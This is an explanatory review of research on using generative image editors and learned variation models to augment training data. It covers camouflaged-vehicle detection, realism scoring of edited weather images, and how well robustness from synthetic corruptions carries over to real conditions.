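Nvidia's newer generators produce higher-quality videos. In *Cosmos 3* (2026), trained annotators gave two new models 2.86 and 2.82 out of 3 for video quality, compared with 2.59 for Cosmos-Transfer 2.5, though the models placed lanes about equally well. These ratings don't measure how much a detector learns from the videos.

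### Camouflage, a change that is rare in photographs

Military camouflage seldom appears in public photographs, which makes it a harder test for an image editor. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, used it in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They had 360 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types, and tested on 303 real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, a covering meant to defeat several kinds of sensor. The vehicles in these pictures are large and easy to find, but it is hard to tell one tank from another, so the experiment is close to classification even though the network also draws boxes.

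Stein and colleagues gave two editors, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2 Dev, written instructions to add each type of camouflage. For the multi-spectral type, they described its appearance because they judged that the editors would not have learned its name. They did not train either editor on any picture from the study at this stage.

They also included an unrealistic control, in which a program laid evenly spaced black bars over 20 to 40% of each picture. If the bars helped as much as the edits, the benefit would come from hiding parts of the vehicle rather than from the look of leaves or nets. The table gives mean average precision (mAP), in per cent, averaged over three runs. Artificial images make up 25% of the training mix unless stated otherwise.

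| Artificial images | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral | All camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 | 56.8 |
| Black bars | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 62.6 |
| Flux | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| Qwen | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 | 69.9 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 | 67.5 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned, 50% artificial | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 64.9 |

Without fine-tuning, Qwen added 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. The black bars added 4.5 and 8.1, so hiding parts of the vehicle explains about a fifth of the gain for foliage and more than half for netting. Accuracy on uncamouflaged vehicles stayed about the same. The choice of editor mattered as much as using one, since Flux did slightly worse than the black bars overall.

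Qwen's edits lowered the score on multi-spectral camouflage by 4.5 points. Stein and colleagues attribute this to the editor's training data, which they think contained many leaves and nets but few multi-spectral coverings. That is plausible, and the edited pictures also looked less realistic, but the researchers couldn't check the explanation because they had no access to the training data.

The drop may have another cause, since the black-bar control lowered the score on multi-spectral camouflage by 4.2 points, almost exactly as much as Qwen did. This camouflage changes a vehicle's surface but leaves most of its outline visible, so the untreated detector already did fairly well, and practice with hidden outlines may not have helped much. The test also has only 69 photographs of this camouflage, and Qwen's score varied by 4.6 points between runs.

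#### Fine-tuning on 14 pairs

Stein and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen separately for each type of camouflage. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W and adds a product of two narrow matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. With a rank of 64, which they used for multi-spectral camouflage, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so training adjusts only 384,000 numbers. Training so few numbers makes it possible to learn from very few images.

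The editor needed pictures of the same vehicle with and without camouflage, which did not exist. Stein and colleagues collected real photographs of camouflaged vehicles, used Qwen to remove the covering, and picked the most convincing results by hand. The artificial picture served as the "before" and the real photograph as the "after". They had 14 such pairs for multi-spectral camouflage, 24 for netting and 37 for foliage, and none included a photograph from the test set.

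With the fine-tuned editor and equal parts real and artificial images, the multi-spectral score rose to 79.8%, 4.4 points above the detector trained without artificial images. Much of this gain may not depend on the editor. Using black bars instead, at the same proportion, gave 77.3%, with a spread of 5.5 points between runs, so the editor's 2.5-point lead could be chance. The mix that was best for multi-spectral camouflage also reduced the score over all camouflage types from 69.9% to 64.9%. Fine-tuning brought no gain for foliage and netting.

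The method is still attractive when an editor fails, because most engineers could find 14 photographs. But it violates the condition that no network trains on changed images of the new objects, because the pairs included some of the vehicle types in the test. The detector never trained on the real camouflaged photographs.

Training on too many edited images made the detector worse. When Stein and colleagues trained it only on Flux's images, its score on uncamouflaged vehicles fell from 86.6% to 28.4%, and with only Qwen's it fell to 72.4%. They think the detector learned to rely on traces that the editor leaves in every picture. Removing the roughly 10% of images with obvious faults made no clear difference, though Gurbindo and colleagues' careful filtering might suggest it would.

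The test photographs came from public websites, so the editors may have trained on some of them. Choosing a change because it is rare doesn't rule this out.

### What realism scores leave out

Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, compared editors by how realistic their results looked. They edited 40 clear photographs from ACDC with four editors (Qwen Image Edit Plus, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and Flux Kontext) and two libraries of hand-written effects, imgaug and Albumentations. Three language models that can process images judged each result next to its original. A result passed if it looked like real fog, rain, snow or night and the rest of the scene was unchanged. The table gives the percentage of positive verdicts for the three best editors and for real ACDC photographs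 of the same conditions.

| Images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 99.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 100 |
| Qwen | 97.5 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 95.8 |
| Gemini | 92.4 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 95.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 91.6 | 81.7 | 85.8 | 84.0 |

Flux Kontext's pass rate averaged 62.6% but was only 17.6% for night scenes, because it made them too dark. The hand-written libraries averaged 26.3% and 24.2% and came close to the editors only in fog, which is mostly a loss of contrast.

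Qwen's snow passed slightly more often than real snow, but that doesn't make it more realistic. Real photographs may show a light dusting that is hard to judge, whereas an editor tends to produce obvious snowfall. Acceptance rates also varied between judges. The Gemini judge accepted 99.4% of the real photographs but only 43.8% of the artificial ones, while the other two accepted more than 70% of the artificial ones. Ruck and colleagues had no human raters and recommend using the scores only to rank the methods.

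The study did not train a recognition network, and other results show that an image's realism is a poor predictor of how much it helps training. The judges rejected three-quarters of the images made with the Albumentations library, yet the library accounted for about half of the gain in Ren and colleagues' lane tests on Nvidia's data. Mohwald and colleagues found that rather abstract night images worked nearly as well as realistic ones for recognising places. Realism did seem to matter for camouflage, where leaves generated by Qwen were far more useful than black bars.

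A high average can also hide the errors that matter most to a classifier. When the judges rejected an imgaug image, it was almost always because of how the weather looked. But two-thirds of Qwen's rejections and nearly three-quarters of GPT-Image-1's were solely for changes to the scene's content. A misplaced tree does no harm in a traffic-sign image, but a 30 redrawn as an 80 makes the training label false. The judges could have missed such errors because they looked at images of whole streets, where a digit on a sign covers only a few pixels.

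### Edited images for classifiers

Segmentation results don't show whether traffic signs are still clear enough to classify after editing. In Luo and colleagues' per-class results for snow, the score for traffic signs rose from 45.7% to 51.5%, but their network only had to find the pixels that belong to a sign, not identify which sign it was. The score for bicycles fell from 41.5% to 34.0%, possibly because the editor had blurred or altered them.

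In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a related fault they call edit leakage, where an instruction to recolour one object also changes its surroundings or edges. They limit this by giving the editor a mask of the region to change and by automatically discarding poor results. The masks come from existing pixel labels, which a dataset of traffic signs may not have. A change of weather also has to affect the whole picture, so a mask can't simply protect the sign from the edit.

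Even without such faults, generated pictures can differ from the photographs in a dataset. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that this difference significantly lowers classification accuracy on Stable Diffusion's pictures of ImageNet classes. The paper reduces the difference by learning new code words for the classes from ImageNet images. Editing a photograph should cause less of this problem than generating a picture from scratch, because much of the original remains.

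Some researchers have trained classifiers on generated edits when images are scarce. *FIA-Edit* (2025) describes a test in which an editor turned minor bleeding in medical images into heavy blood loss, with rotation and flipping as the baseline. This edit changes the bleeding that the classifier has to recognise, whereas an edit from day to night should not change the sign's meaning.

In *Beyond Cropping and Rotation*, Goldfeder, Kaliyur and colleagues (2026) used a program to choose how to alter training images. Their classifiers learned to distinguish similar classes, such as dog breeds or car models, from a handful of photographs. The program tried combinations of diffusion models, small 3D rotations and ordinary augmentation, and kept those that gave the lowest loss on held-out photographs. It could also leave an image unchanged, because they found that every available change can sometimes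 be harmful.

The same safeguard would be useful for weather edits, but it needs suitable photographs to check against. The engineer's labelled photographs of American signs were all taken by day. A program that scored night edits on them would favour edits that help in daylight, and might well leave every image unchanged.

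## What decides whether a reused variation model helps

Reused variation models removed about half of the errors on dark traffic signs but only a tenth of those on bright ones. Such differences seem to depend on whether the model learned the right rule for the change, how well it renders the change, whether the change takes the same form in both datasets, and how closely the test resembles real conditions.

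### Learning the right rule

A variation model can learn a rule that perfectly reproduces the night images in its own dataset but fails on other datasets. Suppose the day images in the model's dataset have an average pixel value of 200 and the night images an average of 50. Dividing every pixel by four fits these averages, and so does subtracting 150. On a new dataset whose day images average 120, division gives an average of 30, which is dark but readable. Subtraction gives −30 for a typical pixel, which the program stores as 0, so an evenly lit sign turns pure black.

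The learning goal in Robey and colleagues' 2020 paper compares whole distributions, so it can rule out some wrong rules. If the day averages ranged from 180 to 220, dividing by 4 would give night averages from 45 to 55, while subtracting 150 would give 30 to 70. Comparing these ranges with real night photographs would distinguish the two rules. But G also has a random setting, δ, and division followed by a random shift of up to 15 levels in either direction can also produce averages from 30 to 70. The goal also places no requirement on images absent from the model dataset, such as those that average 120.

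The GTSRB darkening model had a gap of this kind, because its training images all averaged above 170 or below 40. It still gained 25.4 points on CURE-TSR, so its rule must have worked on many of the new signs. An engineer can check for the worst failures without night photographs by running G on some American day photographs and looking at the results. This would reveal pure black signs, but the engineer might miss a wrong colour cast.

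The rule is clearest in the 2020 tests with background colours. A program had painted the backgrounds, and the variation model learned to turn blue backgrounds red on MNIST digits. Robey and colleagues applied it to five other datasets with painted backgrounds, where the same rule was correct. In a sixth test, they used a model learned on SVHN to remove the colour from MNIST-M images. The table gives percentage accuracy on the changed images, and its third column shows the best result among MDA, MRT and MAT.

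| New dataset | Standard training | Best with reused model | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 47.9 | 89.3 | 41.4 | 79% |
| EMNIST (letters) | 63.5 | 86.1 | 22.6 | 62% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 69.3 | 81.4 | 12.1 | 39% |
| QMNIST (digits) | 87.0 | 98.0 | 11.0 | 85% |
| USPS (digits) | 89.9 | 93.4 | 3.5 | 35% |
| MNIST-M (loss of colour) | 76.1 | 79.2 | 3.1 | 13% |

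The gain of 41.4 points on Japanese characters is the largest in the nine reuse tests. Characters and letters consist of strokes on a flat background, as digits do, so a model that can recolour the space around a 7 can probably do the same around a letter. Clothing fills more of the picture and has many shades of grey, which may explain why reusing the model removed a smaller share of errors on clothing images.

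The small gain on MNIST-M shows that a variation model may not help much even when the variation follows a simple rule. Removing colour is one of the easiest changes to write as a formula, but the digits in MNIST-M are set against patches of colour photographs. A digit that differs from its background mainly in colour may almost vanish in grey, leaving the classifier little to learn from.

### Rendering the change well

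Robey and colleagues tested the effect of a variation model's quality using a model that turned low-contrast SVHN house numbers into high-contrast ones. They saved copies of it after 10, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 training steps. For each copy, they trained classifiers by MRT with ten draws, in five trials, and measured accuracy on real high-contrast SVHN images.

Classifiers were more accurate when trained with copies of the variation model saved later in its training. After 10 steps, the model produced random noise, and the classifier trained with it was about as accurate as one trained the standard way. After 4,000 steps, the model preserved the digits and changed their contrast. Robey and colleagues show the scores only in a graph, but in their separate test on the same shift, standard training scored 55.9% and MRT scored 74.3%, so the graphed scores probably fall in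 that range.

The noise probably did little harm because MRT also trains on the unaltered image. A convincing image with the wrong label could do more harm, which may be why GIT lowered accuracy on iNaturalist, a dataset with thousands of species.

The experiment used only one dataset and shows that quality matters there. The copy that renders house numbers best may not be the best for traffic signs, since longer training could also fit the content encoder more closely to house numbers. Applying all eight copies to a new dataset would show whether it is. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that a learned model is not guaranteed to reflect natural conditions, and they describe the generalisation of generative models as an open problem.

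Even excellent rendering differs somewhat from real photographs. Ruck and colleagues measured how far their edited street scenes were from real bad-weather photographs in a neural network's feature space. The edited scenes were farther away than held-out real photographs, which were at almost no distance. They argue that no editing method can close this gap completely, because an edited picture starts from a scene on a clear day. For example, a snowy street may have fewer cyclists and more parked cars, but a variation model that preserves the scene won't remove cyclists or add cars. This should matter less for a close crop of a sign.

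### One model for both datasets

Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, state formally what a variation model must satisfy for this kind of training to work. They consider a family of domains e, such as hospitals that photograph tissue with different stains and lighting. X is an underlying image with label Y, and Xᵉ is the image as it appears in domain e, with label Yᵉ. Their first assumption is that one function G produces the images of every domain:

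$$X^e \overset{d}{=} G(X,e)\quad\text{for every } e$$

The symbol means that the two sides have the same distribution. The second assumption is that the change leaves the relation between image and label intact:

$$P(Y=y\mid X=x)=P\big(Y^e=y\mid X^e=G(x,e)\big)$$

How a hospital stains a cell doesn't change whether it is cancerous, so a good classifier should give the same answer for x and G(x, e). Robey, Pappas and Hassani call such a classifier G-invariant. They proved that, under the two assumptions, finding the G-invariant classifier with the lowest worst-case loss over all domains is equivalent to finding the one with the lowest ordinary loss on X.

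Their algorithm, MBDG, approximates this with a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions for an image and for its altered version. It raises the penalty's weight while the divergence exceeds a set margin and lowers it otherwise. G is again a MUNIT model, this time learned from the training domains.

On Camelyon17, a dataset of about 400,000 images of possibly cancerous cells, MBDG reached 94.8% accuracy on a hospital absent from training, compared with 73.3% for standard training. This gain of 21.5 points is large even though the standard classifiers varied by 9.9 points between runs. On FMoW, a dataset of about 500,000 satellite images classified by land use, MBDG scored 52.3% and standard training scored 51.3%.

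Robey and colleagues attribute the hospital result to G's ability to vary colour and brightness. This is plausible because a stain changes the colour of a whole image, and MUNIT's style code also acts on the whole image. Satellite images of different places and years, by contrast, can differ in their buildings, roads and vegetation, which a style code can't easily rearrange. Robey and colleagues also replaced G with five kinds of ordinary augmentation in the hospital test. These did well, but the learned model did best.

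The hospital test resembles reuse because the final images come from a new hospital. However, G altered only images from the hospitals it was trained on, and only the classifier had to process images from the new one. In the street-sign example, G itself must process images from a new source.

Reuse is therefore more likely to violate the first assumption than the second. A single G must describe the change from day to night for both European and American signs, although it was fitted only to the European ones. Each dataset may have a suitable function, but the two functions may differ. This may be why the reused model recovered less than half of the possible gain for snow on traffic signs.

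Transfer between domains was uneven in the 2021 paper's tests on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Each test left one of the four domains out of training. MBDG scored 10.4 points higher than standard training on sketches and 2.5 higher on cartoons, but 0.2 lower on photographs and 2.6 lower on paintings. The loss on paintings may be chance, since both methods varied by more than a point between runs. But we would also expect it if G learned little about how paintings differ from the other three domains when it was trained to translate between those three.

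The second assumption fails whenever a change destroys or alters what determines the label, as very heavy rain can do to a sign. This can happen without reuse, but G can damage labels in more ways when the objects are unfamiliar. But the assumption isn't strictly necessary. ColoredMNIST violates it because the link between a digit's colour and its label differs between domains, yet MBDG still averaged 68.5% there. The best competing method reached 40.7%, and the best possible score was 75%.

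G helped on ColoredMNIST because it could turn a red 5 green without changing its shape, which made colour useless for identifying the digit. Just adding G's images to the training set gave 48.3%, so the penalty on inconsistent predictions contributed much of the gain. None of the 2020 reuse tests used such a penalty, and adding one might improve results with a reused model too.

### Artificial changes and real ones

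In all nine reuse tests from 2020, software changed the images in the new dataset. It painted backgrounds, removed the colour from MNIST-M, and added snow, darkness and glare to CURE-TSR. Robey and colleagues never tested a reused model on photographs of the new objects with natural variation. They argue that artificial changes are an effective proxy when real ones aren't available.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give reason to doubt this. They evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions, both artificial and natural. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they defined effective robustness as

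$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where acc₁ is the accuracy of classifier f on ordinary test images and acc₂ its accuracy on the changed ones. The function β gives the acc₂ that standard classifiers typically reach at that level of acc₁. For example, suppose standard classifiers with 76% on ordinary images typically score 63% on a new set. A classifier that scores 76% and 65% then has an effective robustness of 2 points.

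The main natural test was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that some of the same researchers helped collect by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which means it explains about 6% of the differences between classifiers on the new photographs. The correlation for resistance to PGD attacks was −0.05. Accuracy under some individual corruptions, such as changed brightness, was a better predictor. But classifiers trained on brightness changes weren't substantially more robust on ImageNetV2, so the correlation doesn't mean that such training helps.

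ImageNetV2 doesn't test darkness or snow, so there is no reason to expect a night model to help with it. Taori and colleagues' results show that success on software-made changes is weak evidence of general robustness, but not that reuse would fail on real American nights. Their measure also points to a gap in the 2020 reuse tests, which don't report accuracy on clear images. Some of the gains could come from classifiers that were better in all conditions, for instance because they trained on more varied pictures.

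Mintun and colleagues explain why robustness only sometimes carries over. They tested augmentation methods on ten corruptions dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C. The new corruptions were about as difficult for a standard network, but every augmentation method had a higher error on them than on ImageNet-C. AugMix's error rose from 49.2% to 52.4%, and its lead over the standard network shrank from 8.9 points to 5.3. The lead of Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, fell from 8.8 points to 1.1.

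They suggest that robustness carries over to real changes that resemble the training images, and probably won't carry over to others. This could also explain why Hendrycks and others, who studied a different natural shift, were more optimistic than Taori and colleagues. The Hendrycks study used ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. In Taori and colleagues' own analysis, a combination of AugMix and another augmentation method had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R.

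If Mintun and colleagues are right, a variation model, like Patch Gaussian, produces images very similar to those with one kind of change and helps little with other kinds. A model of software-generated snow should help with real snow to the extent that the two look alike.

Newer work on street scenes is more favourable to synthetic tests. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, found that segmentation networks' average scores on synthetic corruptions correlated strongly with their average scores on ACDC's real bad-weather photographs.

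*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also finds that average scores correlate very strongly with ACDC scores, and that scores on corruptions imitating snow, fog or changes in light correlate positively with them. It concludes that researchers don't need to collect photographs of such conditions outdoors. However, both papers correlate raw scores, while Taori and colleagues first remove the effect of ordinary accuracy. Better networks tend to do better on everything, which raises the correlation even if robustness to simulated snow has no specific connection with robustness to real snow. Also, a test that ranks trained networks correctly may still be a poor source of training images.

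Artificial fog can differ from real fog. According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), benchmarks such as ImageNet-C set the severity through a program's parameters and apply it the same way to every image, favoring control over realism. Physical simulations instead vary the fog with distance, density or visibility. On a real street, fog fades a distant sign more than a near one. A variation model learned from ImageNet-C has no examples of fog that depends on distance in this way.

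### Classifiers pretrained on web images

The small traffic-sign classifiers of 2020 were trained only on images of signs. An engineer today could start from a network pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images, which may already have included pictures of snow and darkness. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a very large collection of web images, and easily found pictures similar to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They conclude that a high ImageNet-C score no longer shows whether a network can handle unfamiliar changes or has simply trained on them.

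They built a harder test from six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web, such as replacing small tiles of a photograph with other pictures of similar colour. LAION's distance from the new test was about 70 on a standard measure of the difference between image collections, compared with about 40 from ImageNet-C. Networks with similar scores on ImageNet-C scored very differently on the new distortions. The best networks still matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, so web-scale training can also make networks robust to changes that are rare in the training data.

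A reused variation model may add less when the classifier is already pretrained. Shapiro and colleagues' heavily pretrained segmentation network, for example, gained little from artificial weather. A fair test today would use the same pretrained classifier for the baselines and include real photographs of the new objects.

Augmentation can still help pretrained models, though. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that large pretrained models do well on controlled datasets but are often less effective on real-world ones, which included Camelyon17 and satellite images. With one training algorithm, CausIRL, pretraining raised the average score from 57.6% to 80.8% on controlled datasets and from 48.9% to 65.9% on real-world ones. Some augmentation methods combined with pretraining outperformed the large models, as long as the training data contained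 no misleading link between the label and an irrelevant feature such as colour.

### Two changes at once

A sign at night may also be covered in snow. Robey and colleagues tried to prepare classifiers for such combinations by learning two variation models separately and applying one after the other:

$$G(x,\delta)=G_1\big(G_2(x,\delta),\delta\big)$$

None of the training images had both changes, but all of the test images did. The variation models learned from images with one change at a time. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of classifiers trained either in the standard way or using MDA with three random versions of each image.

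| Dataset | Changes | Standard training | MDA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Higher brightness and higher contrast | 54.9 | 67.2 | 12.3 |
| ImageNet | Higher brightness and lower contrast | 13.6 | 49.9 | 36.3 |
| ImageNet | Higher brightness and snow | 53.3 | 58.3 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet | Higher brightness and fog | 50.3 | 58.8 | 8.5 |
| ImageNet | Lower contrast and fog | 8.4 | 23.2 | 14.8 |

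MDA gained between 5 and 36 points, which is encouraging because G₁ may have had to alter images unlike those it trained on. For example, if G₂ adds snow, a brightness model that learned only from snow-free pictures must then brighten the snow as well. This is a kind of reuse within one dataset, and it makes the assumption that one G fits all the images less likely to hold. The order can matter too, since snow added before darkening becomes grey, while snow added afterwards may stay white.

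The formula as printed also gives both models the same δ, although a given value can have a different effect in each. A δ that produces heavy snow in one model might then always produce the same degree of brightening in the other. Drawing δ separately for G₁ and G₂ would cover more combinations.

Even with both models, accuracy on images with both low contrast and fog was only 23.2%, although Robey and colleagues used the mildest of the five severities for each change. Both changes shrink the differences between light and dark. If each halved them, only a quarter would remain, and rounding the pixel values would erase some faint details. Snow and higher brightness differ more in how they damage an image, and both classifiers scored above 50% on that combination.

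The comparison doesn't show how much of each gain required both models. Robey and colleagues didn't report MDA with G₁ or G₂ alone, and one of them might have been enough for some pairs. They also didn't include AugMix, a natural baseline because it blends several operations by design.
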